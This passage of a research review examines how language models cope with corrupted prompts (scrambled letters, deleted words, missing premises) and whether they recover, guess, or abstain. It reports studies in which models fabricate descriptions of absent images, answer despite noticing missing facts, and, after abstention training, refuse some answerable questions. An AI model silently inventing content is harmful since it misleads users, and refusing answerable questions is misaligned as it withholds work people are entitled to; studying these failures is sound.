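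Byte-level models avoid this problem because they have no fixed list of tokens. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Meta researchers introduced in December 2024, groups raw bytes into patches of varying length. They reported that it handled noisy text better than a token-based model trained on the same data, which suggests that tokenization adds to the harm. But a byte-level model can't use a missing letter, so its advantage should be smaller when letters are missing than when they are out of order. Researchers could test this by running Zhuo and colleagues' shuffled and four-edit problems on a matched pair of models, one with a tokenizer and one without.

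### What the spelling settles and what the context settles

Some scrambled words could be more than one word, even when all their letters are present. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted them in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Of almost 1.1 million distinct words, only 0.12% cannot be told apart from another word when the order of their inner letters is unknown, as with "form" and "from". This rises to 1.27% when the order of all the letters is unknown.

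Few words in the vocabulary are ambiguous when scrambled, but those few are used often. They include "who" and "how", which share the same letters, and "with", which shares its letters with "whit". Sperduti and Moreo had 36 million test sentences containing such words for the harsher form of scrambling. They blanked out the ambiguous word in each sentence and checked which candidate BERT, Google's 2018 model, rated more likely. BERT rated the correct word more likely 97% of the time for both the harsher and milder forms of scrambling.

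That result is better evidence about English than about how models represent scrambled words. BERT saw a clean sentence with one blank, whereas a model reading a scrambled prompt has to rely on surrounding words that are also scrambled. Always choosing the more common word would also do well on pairs like "with" and "whit". Sperduti and Moreo separately trained small BERT models from scratch on scrambled text and found a smaller loss than they had expected. This is more direct evidence that a model can learn to manage without letter order, though it doesn't show how an ordinary chat model does it.

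Spelling seems to matter more than context. Kaplan and colleagues normally gave Llama 2 the 100 tokens before each split word, and removing them lowered the match rate only slightly. Sperduti and Moreo cite research from 2025 in which large language models relied more on the form of a scrambled word than on the words around it. Moffett and Dhingra's *Close or Cloze?* (2025) compares how well models restore deliberately damaged words with and without a surrounding sentence. Among open models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, those that did better on isolated words also tended to do better with context. This is a correlation across a few models, and a generally stronger model might do better at both. Still, it is consistent with models using spelling to narrow the choice to a few words and context to pick one. For example, the spelling in "nroth depot" is almost enough to identify "north", but "nouth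 depot" could be "north depot" or "south depot", so the model needs context to choose.

### Where damage pulls the model's attention

Damage to one word can also affect how a model handles the rest of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues propose that damaged tokens draw attention away from the text that matters, an effect they call attention diversion. When letters were swapped in 30% of words, damaged tokens received 17% of the attention in Llama 3.1 8B and 53% in Qwen3.5-9B. In one maths problem that Llama got wrong after the damage, they received 67% of the attention in the middle layers, and the model answered with a number copied from the problem.

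The amount of diversion is only correlated with wrong answers, and the correlation is weak. Accuracy fell much further on the maths problems than on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, even though the maths problems showed less diversion. Once the analysis accounted for whether the damage had hit a numeral, the amount of diversion no longer helped to predict which answers would be wrong.

Interventions are more informative. When Zhu and colleagues reduced attention to unusual-looking tokens, accuracy on maths fell by up to 31 points. This suggests that the model needs the broken pieces to work out the original words, although the method may also have suppressed some intact tokens. They then reran each damaged problem with the attention pattern, the token embeddings or both taken from the run on the undamaged version. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each change recovered, with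 negative values where accuracy fell further.

| Restored from the clean run | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Embeddings only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Correct attention helps little if the tokens it leads to are wrong. In three of the four models, restoring both the attention and the tokens recovered about half the loss or more. These changes show cause, but each figure comes from only 100 problems, and the margins of error are wide. Qwen's are the widest because it had lost only 14 points to begin with.

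From these and other tests, Zhu and colleagues conclude that broken tokens are the main reason for the failures. That is hard to reconcile with the small losses on clean text with broken tokens. Restoring the clean embeddings brings back both the correct characters and the normal tokens, so it can't separate the effect of broken tokens from that of wrong characters. Zhu and colleagues also found that prompts with more new tokens were more likely to fail, but they pooled prompts with 5% to 30% of words damaged, and heavier damage both creates more new tokens and destroys more information.

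Their own comparison of error types suggests the opposite. They gave Llama 3.3 70B maths problems in which 20% of words had errors like those made by text-scanning software. This produced about three times as many new tokens as swapping letters in 10% of words. Yet the model solved 93% of the problems with scanning errors, compared with 79% after the swaps and 95% with clean text. They suggest that scanning errors break words into more familiar pieces. Swaps can also rearrange the digits of a number, which would hurt accuracy however the tokenizer split the number.

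### Following the damage through layers and heads

Chan and colleagues tracked damage through the layers of GPT-2 by comparing its hidden states for clean and damaged text. Character errors and typos produced the least similar states, while shuffling a run of whole tokens left them fairly similar. But a typo often changes the number of tokens, so the comparison matches states from different words. This misalignment may explain some of the apparent disruption.

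Chan and colleagues also tested GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within its layers. After replacing or shuffling 30% of the tokens, they restored the clean output of one head at a time and measured how much of the model's performance returned. The heads that helped most tended to be those that copy the tokens they attend to, with a correlation of 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. Restoring a head's output tests that head's causal effect, but the link with copying is only a correlation, as they point out. The method works only when the clean and damaged texts have matching token positions, so they couldn't apply it to misspelt words.

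Nobody has yet explained why large models tolerate shuffled letters so well. Zhuo and colleagues credit rotary position embedding, a common method of encoding each token's position by rotating its numbers by an angle that depends on that position. Neighbouring positions get similar angles, so the model might still process the letters of a shuffled word as a group. This is a conjecture, because they didn't compare models with different position methods. It also can't explain the differences between the models they tested. Llama 3.1 70B and the Qwen3 models all use rotary embedding, but their scores ranged from below 1% to above 70% when every eligible word was shuffled. Training otherwise similar models with different position methods would test the idea properly.

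### Does writing out a clean version help?

Models often begin an answer to a damaged problem by writing out a corrected version. Zhuo and colleagues found that, with 30% of words shuffled, Qwen3-30B (without reasoning) wrote an accurate version in 86% of its answers and a flawed one in 14%. It solved 81% of the problems it had rewritten accurately and 11% of those it had rewritten with mistakes. The gap may partly reflect difficulty, since a problem that is easy to restore may also be easy to solve.

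To test whether rewriting itself helps, they either told the model to rewrite the problem or told it not to. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Damage | No instruction | Must rewrite | Must not rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of words shuffled | 71.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 60.5 | 64.6 | 56.6 |
| 70% shuffled | 51.3 | 51.8 | 43.1 |
| All shuffled | 40.7 | 34.5 | 35.0 |
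| Four edits in 30% of words | 48.2 | 48.7 | 47.6 |
| Four edits in 50% | 29.5 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| Four edits in 70% | 12.2 | 9.1 | 14.5 |
| Four edits in all | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 |

When up to 70% of the words were shuffled, the model scored 7 to 9 points higher if it was required to write a clean version than if it was forbidden to. When every word was shuffled, both instructions lowered the score, and rewriting had no clear benefit. Rewriting also didn't help with light four-edit damage and seemed to do slight harm at 50% and 70%, probably because the model wrote down wrong guesses and then relied on them.

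When told not to write out the clean text first, the model solved more than two-thirds of the lightly shuffled problems. If it obeyed that instruction, most of the reading must happen inside the network. Given "the" with an invisible character after each letter, the model writes "the" as a single token rather than letter by letter, which suggests that it has already identified the word. Writing out the whole problem probably helps more with fitting the words together than with identifying each one.

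Rewriting is more useful when the noise hides the letters without removing any. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of the problems. This rose to 66.0% with an instruction to strip out the invisible characters first, and to 78.8% with a worked example in the prompt. Part of the gain may come from the prompt's explanation that the noise was there.

Restoring a damaged prompt with mistakes can be worse than not rewriting it. Without special instructions, the model solved 93% of the invisible-character problems it had restored accurately, 33% of those it hadn't rewritten and 28% of those it had restored with mistakes. Zhuo and colleagues describe one such mistake, in which the model's answer turns a robe needing two bolts of blue fibre into a robot taking two blue balls. The new sentence is readable, and nothing in it shows that the model has changed the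 problem.

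## What happens when whole words are missing?

The effect of losing a word depends mostly on which word it is. If the depot order loses "the", it becomes "Send 150 units to north depot on Friday, but not before noon", and nobody would misunderstand it. If it loses "north", the warehouse has to choose between depots. If it loses "not", the sentence is still fluent, but the delivery is now due before noon. Each case removes one word in thirteen, so reporting only the word corruption rate hides the differences between them.

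Six of the thirteen words can't be inferred from the rest of the order: "150", "north", "Friday", "not", "before" and "noon". If one word disappears at random, even a perfect reader can recover the order only 54% of the time. If each word has an independent 10% chance of disappearing, all six remain 53% of the time. At 30%, that falls to 12%, and at 50% to less than 2%. A score on prompts with missing words therefore depends on how many of the prompts are still answerable as well as on the model's skill.

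### Deleting most of a coding problem

A model can also score well because it doesn't need the missing words. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, deleted text from 50 problems on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They first removed the worked examples and the limits on input size, leaving a description of the task and a few lines of starter code. They then deleted more of the description in each of ten steps, but kept the punctuation and code. After each step, they asked the model for a Python program and ran it against the tests for the original problem.

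Every problem came in two versions. One kept the name of the function the model had to write, and the other replaced it with the uninformative name "solved". The study covers six models, but the deletion test used only GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all in use in 2025.

With the function name in place, deleting words had almost no effect. The models solved 85% to 92% of the undamaged problems. With words deleted, the median pass rate was about 85%, and no model fell below 80%. Two models improved by 2 to 4 points partway through. With the name masked, the median was 65%. Each of the first seven deletions then lowered the pass rate by only 1 to 4 points, and the sharp fall came near the end.

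It isn't clear how much text the models had left. The abstract and results report a loss of 90%, but the method section describes deleting 10% of the *remaining* tokens at each step. Ten such steps would leave 0.9^10 of the description, or about 35%, so the loss would be about 65%. The paper also places the sharp fall in the masked version after at least 80% of the words had gone, which these steps would never reach. Either the stated method or the percentages must be wrong. The 85% pass rate is ambiguous too, since the paper presents it both as an average over the steps and as the rate after the last one. The difference matters little there because the curve is nearly flat. But if the masked version's 65% pass rate is also an average over the steps, its rate after the last deletion could be well below that.

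Even at a loss of 65%, the most likely explanation for the flat curve is that the models recognised many of the problems and wrote memorised answers, rather than working from the remaining text. A programming problem contains small rules, such as what to return when no answer exists, and the tests check them. Once those rules are deleted, a model can pass only by guessing them or already knowing them. LeetCode problems and their solutions are all over the web, and a function name such as "countSegments" is almost enough to identify one. Masking the function name alone lowered scores by about 20 points, more than deleting a large part of the description did.

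The masked score also does not measure reading alone. The starter code still had the function's inputs and the class name "Solution", which LeetCode uses throughout. But some of these problems are simple, and a third of the description plus a helpful name might be enough for a programmer who had never seen them. Testing the models on newly written problems with the same deletions would separate memory from good use of the remaining clues, but Ismailov and Asanova did not include this control. They also required code every time, which ruled out clarifying questions about the missing details.

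Either way, the 85% figure doesn't apply to something like the depot order, because no model has seen this customer's order before and nothing in the surrounding text would hint at the missing words the way the function name does.

### Changing one key word

If the models were relying on memory, they should also miss small changes that matter. Ismailov and Asanova tested this by having Claude Sonnet 4 replace one word in a problem, for example "max" with "min", so that the original solution should no longer be correct. They kept the original tests and counted a failure as a sign that the model had responded to the change. Only 54% of the programs failed when the function name was left in place, compared with 66% when it was masked. Part of the difference may come from conflicting evidence, because a function name can still contain "max" after the description has changed to "min".

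The 54% is a rough measure. A program that fails the old tests may correctly solve the new problem or may be broken, and the models already failed some unchanged problems. Passing programs may also be correct, if the new word makes no difference to the tests. The changes also accumulated over up to ten steps, and for most models fewer than 30% of programs still passed by the tenth. The effect of a single changed word was therefore probably smaller than 54%.

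The other three models, o4-mini-high, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that reasons before answering, were given only the masked word-change tests. They were no more sensitive to key-word changes than the non-reasoning models, and passed the old tests 1.6 points more often, a gap that chance could explain. In a related test, Claude replaced ordinary words with obscure ones, and 56% of the programs still passed with the function name in place. One problem asked for the number of runs of "non-space characters" in a text. When "characters" became "phonemes" (units of sound), all six models still split the text at the spaces. That may be the most sensible reading of a strange question, so this result is weaker evidence of inattention than the result of changing "max" to "min".

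Newer models also overlook words that reverse a question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions that a model had answered correctly, which made the original answer wrong. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", which can be answered with any city except Madrid. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 60.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 48.0%. Among six open models, the rate ranged from 28.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 62.6% for Gemma 3 27B.

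Models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues examined open models internally and traced this to how the models handle negation. The models weaken the original answer and strengthen a favourite alternative of the same type, such as "Paris", but they still give the original answer if it is strong enough. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) likewise reports that models responded to negation internally even when their final answers were wrong.

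These questions are odd, and a reader might reasonably take "not" for a mistake. Models may handle "not before noon" much better, because it is ordinary English and there is no famous answer they might give instead. But the results show how a deletion test can mislead. If a tester removes "not" from a question and still marks the original answer as correct, a model that ignores "not" would give the same answer both times and look perfectly robust.

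### Which words can go?

Much of the evidence on missing words comes from prompt compression, which shortens prompts to save money and time. *An Empirical Study on Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared random deletion with six compression programs. The scores are averages across GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all much older than current models.

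| GSM8K maths problems | Solved |
|---|---|
| Full prompt | 33.7% |
| Half removed by LLMLingua, the best compressor on this task | 29.7% |
| Half removed at random | 3.0% |

LLMLingua uses a small language model to find and remove tokens that are easy to predict from the others. At the same nominal rate, removing these tokens lowered the score by 4 points, while deleting tokens without this selection lowered it almost to zero. These models scored low even on full prompts, so the set-up probably didn't suit them, but the difference is still large.

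Random deletion lowered accuracy far less on three sets of questions with only two possible answers. On one set, which asks whether someone in a chain of liars is telling the truth, accuracy fell only from 55.6% to 53.2%, but guessing would score about 50%, so it had little room to fall.

Deleting only function words, such as "the", "of" and "but", does much less damage. Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, removed them from 1,242 prompts and compared GPT-4o mini's replies with its replies to the full prompts. This cut the number of tokens by 29.6%, and the replies had a similarity score of 0.913, where 1 means identical. Replies to practically unchanged prompts scored 0.978, so the deletions altered the replies slightly. Replies changed most when the task was to choose the most plausible next sentence in a story, perhaps because small words help to establish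 the exact situation. The study did not check whether the replies were correct.

Chokshi protected negations, question words and names, because deleting "not" could reverse a prompt. This is sensible, but deleting the other words on the list can still change a prompt's meaning. The list comes from NLTK, a widely used Python toolkit, and includes "before", "after", "above" and "below". Deleting the unprotected words from the depot order would leave "Send 150 units north depot Friday, not noon". Without "before", the warehouse could deliver at nine in the morning.

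Exam scores measure the harm more directly. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) deleted different kinds of small words from the MMLU exam and tested four small open models.

| Model | Full text | No articles | No function words | No punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43.0% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 41.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.3% | 41.3% | 35.9% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8% | 38.6% | 34.7% | 39.1% |
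| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2% | 35.6% | 33.2% | 34.8% |

Removing "a", "an" and "the" lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. Removing all function words lowered Llama 3 8B's score by 6.5 points, more than a third of its 18-point lead over guessing on four-option questions. Some of those words probably carried meaning, as "before" does in the depot order. To limit this problem, Razzhigaev and colleagues also had GPT-4o delete only the function words and punctuation it classified as unnecessary. Scores still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points.

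One possible reason is that models store information about earlier text at these small words. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a model's hidden states at a single token, and it did better with articles, prepositions and punctuation than with nouns. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that losing the stored information caused the lower scores. The scores may also have fallen because text without function words is unlike most of what the models learned from. Zhang and colleagues found that removing every "the" made almost no difference while removing every "a" did some harm, and they offer a similar, also speculative, explanation.

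Removing even one word that seems to carry little meaning can change what a model writes next. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) removed words one at a time from the text that Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 models were continuing. In one example, removing "and" lowered the probability of "complete" as the next word from 14.4% to 8.5%, making "significant" the most likely next word at 12.1%. When asked whether removing "and" would change its prediction, the model answered no. The researchers found such mismatches between a model's answer and the actual effect in every model they tested, though how often they occurred varied widely.

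A different next word may not change the answer, and the two words in this example were almost equally likely from the start. Influential words can even be harmful. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed one that the model had classed as irrelevant, accuracy on maths problems rose by as much as 8.9 points. A model's classification of words as irrelevant therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing them.

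### Missing words compared with damaged letters

Removing a word usually does more harm than misspelling it, because a misspelt word still gives some evidence of the intended word. Garg and Beck (2026) made one of the fairer comparisons in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*. They tested five models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, on science, common-sense and reading questions. They deleted words, replaced them with function words, shuffled their inner letters or added irrelevant sentences, each at the same rates, from 10% to 100% of the tokens in the damaged part of the prompt.

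Deletion and replacement lowered accuracy most, shuffling lowered it less, and irrelevant sentences lowered it least. Accuracy fell more on reading questions than on the two multiple-choice tests. Garg and Beck never damaged the answer choices or the words in a passage that contained the answer, so their test measures how well models cope with damage to the surrounding text. In the depot order, the equivalent would be to protect "150" and then ask how many units to send. A real fault could remove the answer itself, and even a very capable model could not make up for that.

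Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, found the same order of harm in health-related tasks. The models judged the sentiment of short messages, identified the type of disease in a medical abstract and answered questions about medical notes. The study identifies the models only as GPT, Llama and BlueBERT (a relative of BERT for medical text), so it's hard to tell how current they are. Each row of the table covers 24 cases, and each case is one combination of model, task and damage level.

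| Damage | Score rose | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Words replaced by sound-alikes | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Words removed | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Removing words never helped, and it was the only kind of damage that cut a score by more than half. But how much more harmful it was than the other kinds is uncertain, partly because the damage levels don't match. Joshi and colleagues removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the words but replaced only 10%, 20% or 30% with sound-alikes. The paper gives the typo levels as 10%, 30% and 50% of characters, but it also describes choosing words and changing 20% to 50% of the letters in each, which would damage far fewer characters.

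The deletions also removed a larger share of the content words than their rates suggest. The researchers removed only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, but calculated the rate from all the words. In a ten-word sentence with five such words, the 10% level removes one of the five, and the 50% level removes them all. This is nearly the opposite of the function-word tests, so a worse result is unsurprising.

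Some of the improvements didn't come from better reading either. In one case, a model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as describing a tumour, but the dataset's label was "digestive system disease". Damaging words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer" hid the evidence for the model's equally reasonable answer, so it switched to the official one and the score went up.

In *Robust Transmission of Punctured Text with Large Language Model-based Recovery*, Park, Noh and Yang (2025) proposed sending only some of a text's characters by radio and having GPT-3.5 Turbo restore the rest. They removed either single characters or whole words from 500 sentences of European Parliament debates, with the same total number of characters missing in both cases. The restored text was closer to the original when single characters were missing than when whole words were.

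The depot order shows why this is plausible. Removing "depot" takes five letters from a single word. Removing one letter from each of five words also takes five letters, but it leaves "Send 150 u*its to the n*rth dep*t on Fr*day, but not bef*re noon", which a reader can easily restore.

But Park and colleagues gave the characters two large advantages. Their program chose characters that would be easy to restore by counting how many dictionary words would fit each gap. In "summer", for example, it would drop the "e" first, because only one word fits what remains. The receiver also knew the pattern of omissions and put an asterisk in each gap. The missing words were chosen at random, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in results comes from omitting characters rather than words. A fairer test would omit both at random and mark all the gaps.

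### One long gap or many short ones

Nearly all these tests remove scattered words, although a lost packet would usually remove a continuous run. The two kinds of loss leave very different text. *RMCW* (2026), a paper about hidden marks that identify AI-written text, gives examples of both from a news report about air strikes in Iraq. Deleting 20% of the words at random produced phrases such as "Sunni militants the north-eastern Iraqi city of Erbil", which is clearly missing a verb. A 50% burst deletion is harder to notice, even though it removed more text, because it took out the beginning of the report and left a passage that still reads well. That passage mentions "the strikes" without explaining who carried them out.

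No published experiment seems to compare scattered word deletions with the loss of one continuous run on current models, with the same share of words removed, but simple probability suggests how they differ. Suppose the answer to a question depends on one 13-word sentence in a 2,400-word document, and a fault removes 10% of the words. Scattered deletion damages the sentence 75% of the time, but removes an average of just 1.3 of its words. Losing a single run of 240 words affects the sentence only about 12% of the time, but nearly always removes all of it when it does.

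A good reader could therefore recover from many of the scattered losses, while a burst would leave most questions unaffected and make the rest unanswerable. Scattered losses are no easier to recover from when a fact depends on one word, such as "150", because that word goes missing about one time in ten under either kind of loss. A test full of such facts could give similar scores for both, even though the damaged texts look very different.

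Some evidence suggests that keeping a missing word's place helps. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) reports that deleting function words lowered language models' accuracy on a grammar test more than leaving the words in position and blocking the models' attention to them. The blocked words were in effect blanks, so the models still had the correct spacing between the remaining words. Grammar tests are very different from orders and instructions, but the result fits the theory that an erasure is easier to handle than a deletion.

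## Do models recover the meaning, guess, or notice the gap?

If the quantity is missing from the depot order, one model may book 150 units without comment while another responds with a question about how many to send. A test that scores only the final answer would give the first model full marks and the second none. Separating five outcomes is more useful, and the table shows them for a model that turns warehouse orders into bookings.

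| Outcome | Text that arrives | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Send 150 units to the nroth depot on Friday, but not before noon. | Books 150 units for the north depot, which the text still determines |
| Memorised answer | Send units to the north depot on Friday, but not before noon. | Books 150 units because this exact order was in its training data |
| Silent fill-in | The same | Books 100 units and mentions no problem |
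| Stated assumption | The same | Books 150 units and adds that the order gave no quantity, so it used the customer's usual one |
| Abstention | The same | Books nothing and asks how many units to send |

Accuracy doesn't distinguish recovering the meaning from recalling a memorised answer, since both match the original. Memorisation is probably how models solved coding problems with most of the words missing. A guess can also match the original. Suppose an order arrives with the quantity missing, and nine in ten of that customer's orders are for 150 units. A model that always books 150 without mentioning the gap will be right 90% of the time, while a model that always asks for the quantity will score zero. But the first model's right answers are still guesses, because it would have booked 150 whatever quantity the customer had written.

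Models can often guess the right answer to a question about a picture they were not given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images and videos from six benchmarks and put the questions to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without seeing an X-ray, so it must have relied on patterns in the questions.

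Asadi and colleagues then asked questions about pictures they had never supplied. Every model they tested described the missing pictures with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. The invented details included car number plates and medical diagnoses. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing medical image, and it named illnesses far more often than it reported a normal result. Filling a gap without saying so is therefore not necessarily a safe default.

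### Removing a fact that the answer needs

Most evidence on missing text comes from maths problems that researchers have made unanswerable. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024) introduced a set of 5,200 problems, half of them unanswerable. Maths suits this purpose because it is easy to spot when a model gives a definite number for a problem that has no answer.

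Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, deleted one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems, and people checked that the problems could no longer be solved. For example, one problem still gives the length of each sprint and the number of sprints per session, but not the number of sessions a week. The table shows how often models pointed out the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing number.

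| Model | Trained for long reasoning? | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | Yes | 55.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | No | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (Alibaba) | No | 44.0% |
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | Yes | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 16.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Yes | 16.0% |

The fairest comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and s1.1-32B, because s1.1 is Qwen2.5 with extra training in reasoning. That training cut abstention from 44% to 16%. The result for o1 suggests that reasoning training doesn't always reduce abstention, though OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1 to explain the difference.

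DeepSeek R1 expressed doubt that the question could be solved in 95.5% of its responses to the incomplete problems, typically by the second step of its reasoning. It usually gave an answer anyway, and its responses averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 for the complete problems. Fan and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for reaching an answer and does little to limit the length of their reasoning. Fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on just 50 of R1's responses to unsolvable formulas made it write longer answers and abstain less often.

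In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in maths and science problems. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average across the two pairs of models compared, and the reasoning models often invented the missing context. Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions but did not improve abstention, and on one dataset made it worse. Larger Llama models were no better at abstaining than smaller ones.

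These figures probably overstate how often models stop and ask. Kirichenko and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if it avoided a direct answer in any way, including by adding caveats, so some of the responses they counted may have stated an assumption instead of asking.

### Noticing the gap and acting on it

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately whether a model noticed in its reasoning that information was missing and whether it declined to answer. They also tried two remedies. One was a prompt telling the model to check that it had everything it needed before solving the problem. The other was training the model to write down whether the question was answerable and to stop there if it wasn't.

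| Model and remedy | Noticed the gap | Abstained | Answered complete questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, none | 52.9% | 21.1% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, training | 72.9% | 72.4% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B, none | 45.3% | 18.6% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B, prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B, training | 88.7% | 88.5% | 92.4% |

Without a remedy, both models answered most of the questions whose gaps they had noticed. Training nearly eliminated this, but the trained models also refused 5% to 8% of the questions they could have answered. With the prompt alone, Qwen abstained almost as often as it did after training, and it refused far fewer questions it could have answered. Most of its remaining errors came from gaps it never noticed, and training did not reduce those errors any further.

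A prompt does not always remove the difference, though. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, warned every model that information might be missing and told it to abstain if so. Reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters still abstained less reliably than people, and the extra reasoning training again made abstention less reliable. The people had an easier task in one respect, because they saw examples of both kinds of question before choosing between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to write a free answer.

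Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the first mention of the gap came within about the first quarter of the models' reasoning, so they trained four small models with a reward that favours stopping at that point. If sentence *k* of *n* contains that first mention, the reward falls in proportion to (*n* − *k*)/*n*, the share of the reasoning that follows. Abstention on unanswerable questions rose by 17.5 points on average (the abstract gives 14.7%), while accuracy on answerable ones fell by 3 points.

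When told to ask a clarifying question, models can usually pick the right one in simple cases. *QuestBench* (2025) tests whether a model picks the right question when a problem is missing one fact. OpenAI's o1-preview did so for 91% of school maths problems, but only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. GPT-4o scored 87%, 27% and 24%. The scores don't measure how often the models would ask without being told to.

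### Are newer models more careful?

Developers report large improvements in how newer models handle missing content. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a test on questions about charts with all the charts removed. The older o3 model gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In Anthropic's tests on prompts with missing context, summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.8% and the best earlier Claude model scored 80.8%. Mythos Preview was released to selected organisations in April 2026.

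Outside researchers have found much less caution. In tests by Asadi and colleagues, which covered 20 subjects instead of one, GPT-5 was among the models that described missing pictures more than 60% of the time. Perhaps GPT-5 learned to notice missing charts better than other missing pictures. When Asadi and colleagues added the kind of instructions that benchmarks normally use, most models invented pictures 90% to 100% of the time.

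*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) removed the person or thing that a question was about. Five models asked for clarification or refused on 33.7% of these prompts and answered the rest. Among 469 cases in which a model answered both the complete and the incomplete version, the answer went from right to wrong in 97 and from wrong to right in 20.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports, into "Unaware", "Assume" and "Ask". When a request lacked key details, every agent was most often unaware of the gap. When an agent noticed it, it usually stated an assumption and continued. Stating an assumption did not reliably improve the answer, but it gives the user a chance to correct the assumption.

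*When Confidence Fails* (2026) offers only limited evidence about whether models notice gaps in a prompt. After the researchers removed the correct option from clinical questions, GPT-5 picked a wrong answer 80.8% of the time, although it could have chosen "insufficient information". But a model might reasonably think that it had enough information to answer the question and look for the closest remaining option.

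### How far the results carry over to damaged prompts

Almost all these studies remove a chosen fact and leave the remaining text clean. A transmission fault removes whatever it hits, which is often unimportant or easy to restore. A model that correctly abstains on every unanswerable maths problem could therefore still abstain unnecessarily on a noisy link, for example whenever "the" is missing.

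A missing number in a maths problem is also easy to notice, because nobody can finish the calculation without it. A missing quantity in the depot order is similarly easy to notice, because a booking needs one. But if the order loses "but not before noon", the remaining text is still a complete and sensible order. No reader could tell from the text alone that a condition is missing, so even a model with perfect scores on missing-premise tests would book a morning delivery.

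Some kinds of damage resemble the tests. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question, which is much like losing the first packet of a prompt. Fan and colleagues also swapped the questions between simple maths problems, so that a story about cookies ended with a question about pencils. This is like a fault that joins blocks from two messages. Ten of their twelve models, including DeepSeek R1, abstained on at least 84% of these problems, so an obvious mismatch seems much easier for models to act on than a missing number.

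Transmission damage also often leaves traces, such as half a word at the edge of a gap. Zhu and colleagues identified damaged words fairly well using only the unusual number of tokens those words produced, with an F1 score of 0.70 to 0.75. (F1 combines the share of damaged words found with the share of flagged words that were damaged, and 1 is perfect.) This method can't find a wrong digit, because "350" looks as normal as "150".

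Models' internal states also contain some information about the damage. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier on the hidden state after a model's first layer, using only the damaged prompt. Given one prompt that the model later got wrong and one that it got right, the classifier would pick out the failure 78% of the time on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable, but don't abstain when it isn't. Neither finding means that visible damage makes a model more careful.

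Language models' skill at producing fluent text can make them less faithful to damaged text. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models by altering characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic and asking the models to transcribe exactly what was on the page. All five strayed further from the displayed text than two traditional text-scanning programs did.

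### Does marking the gap help?

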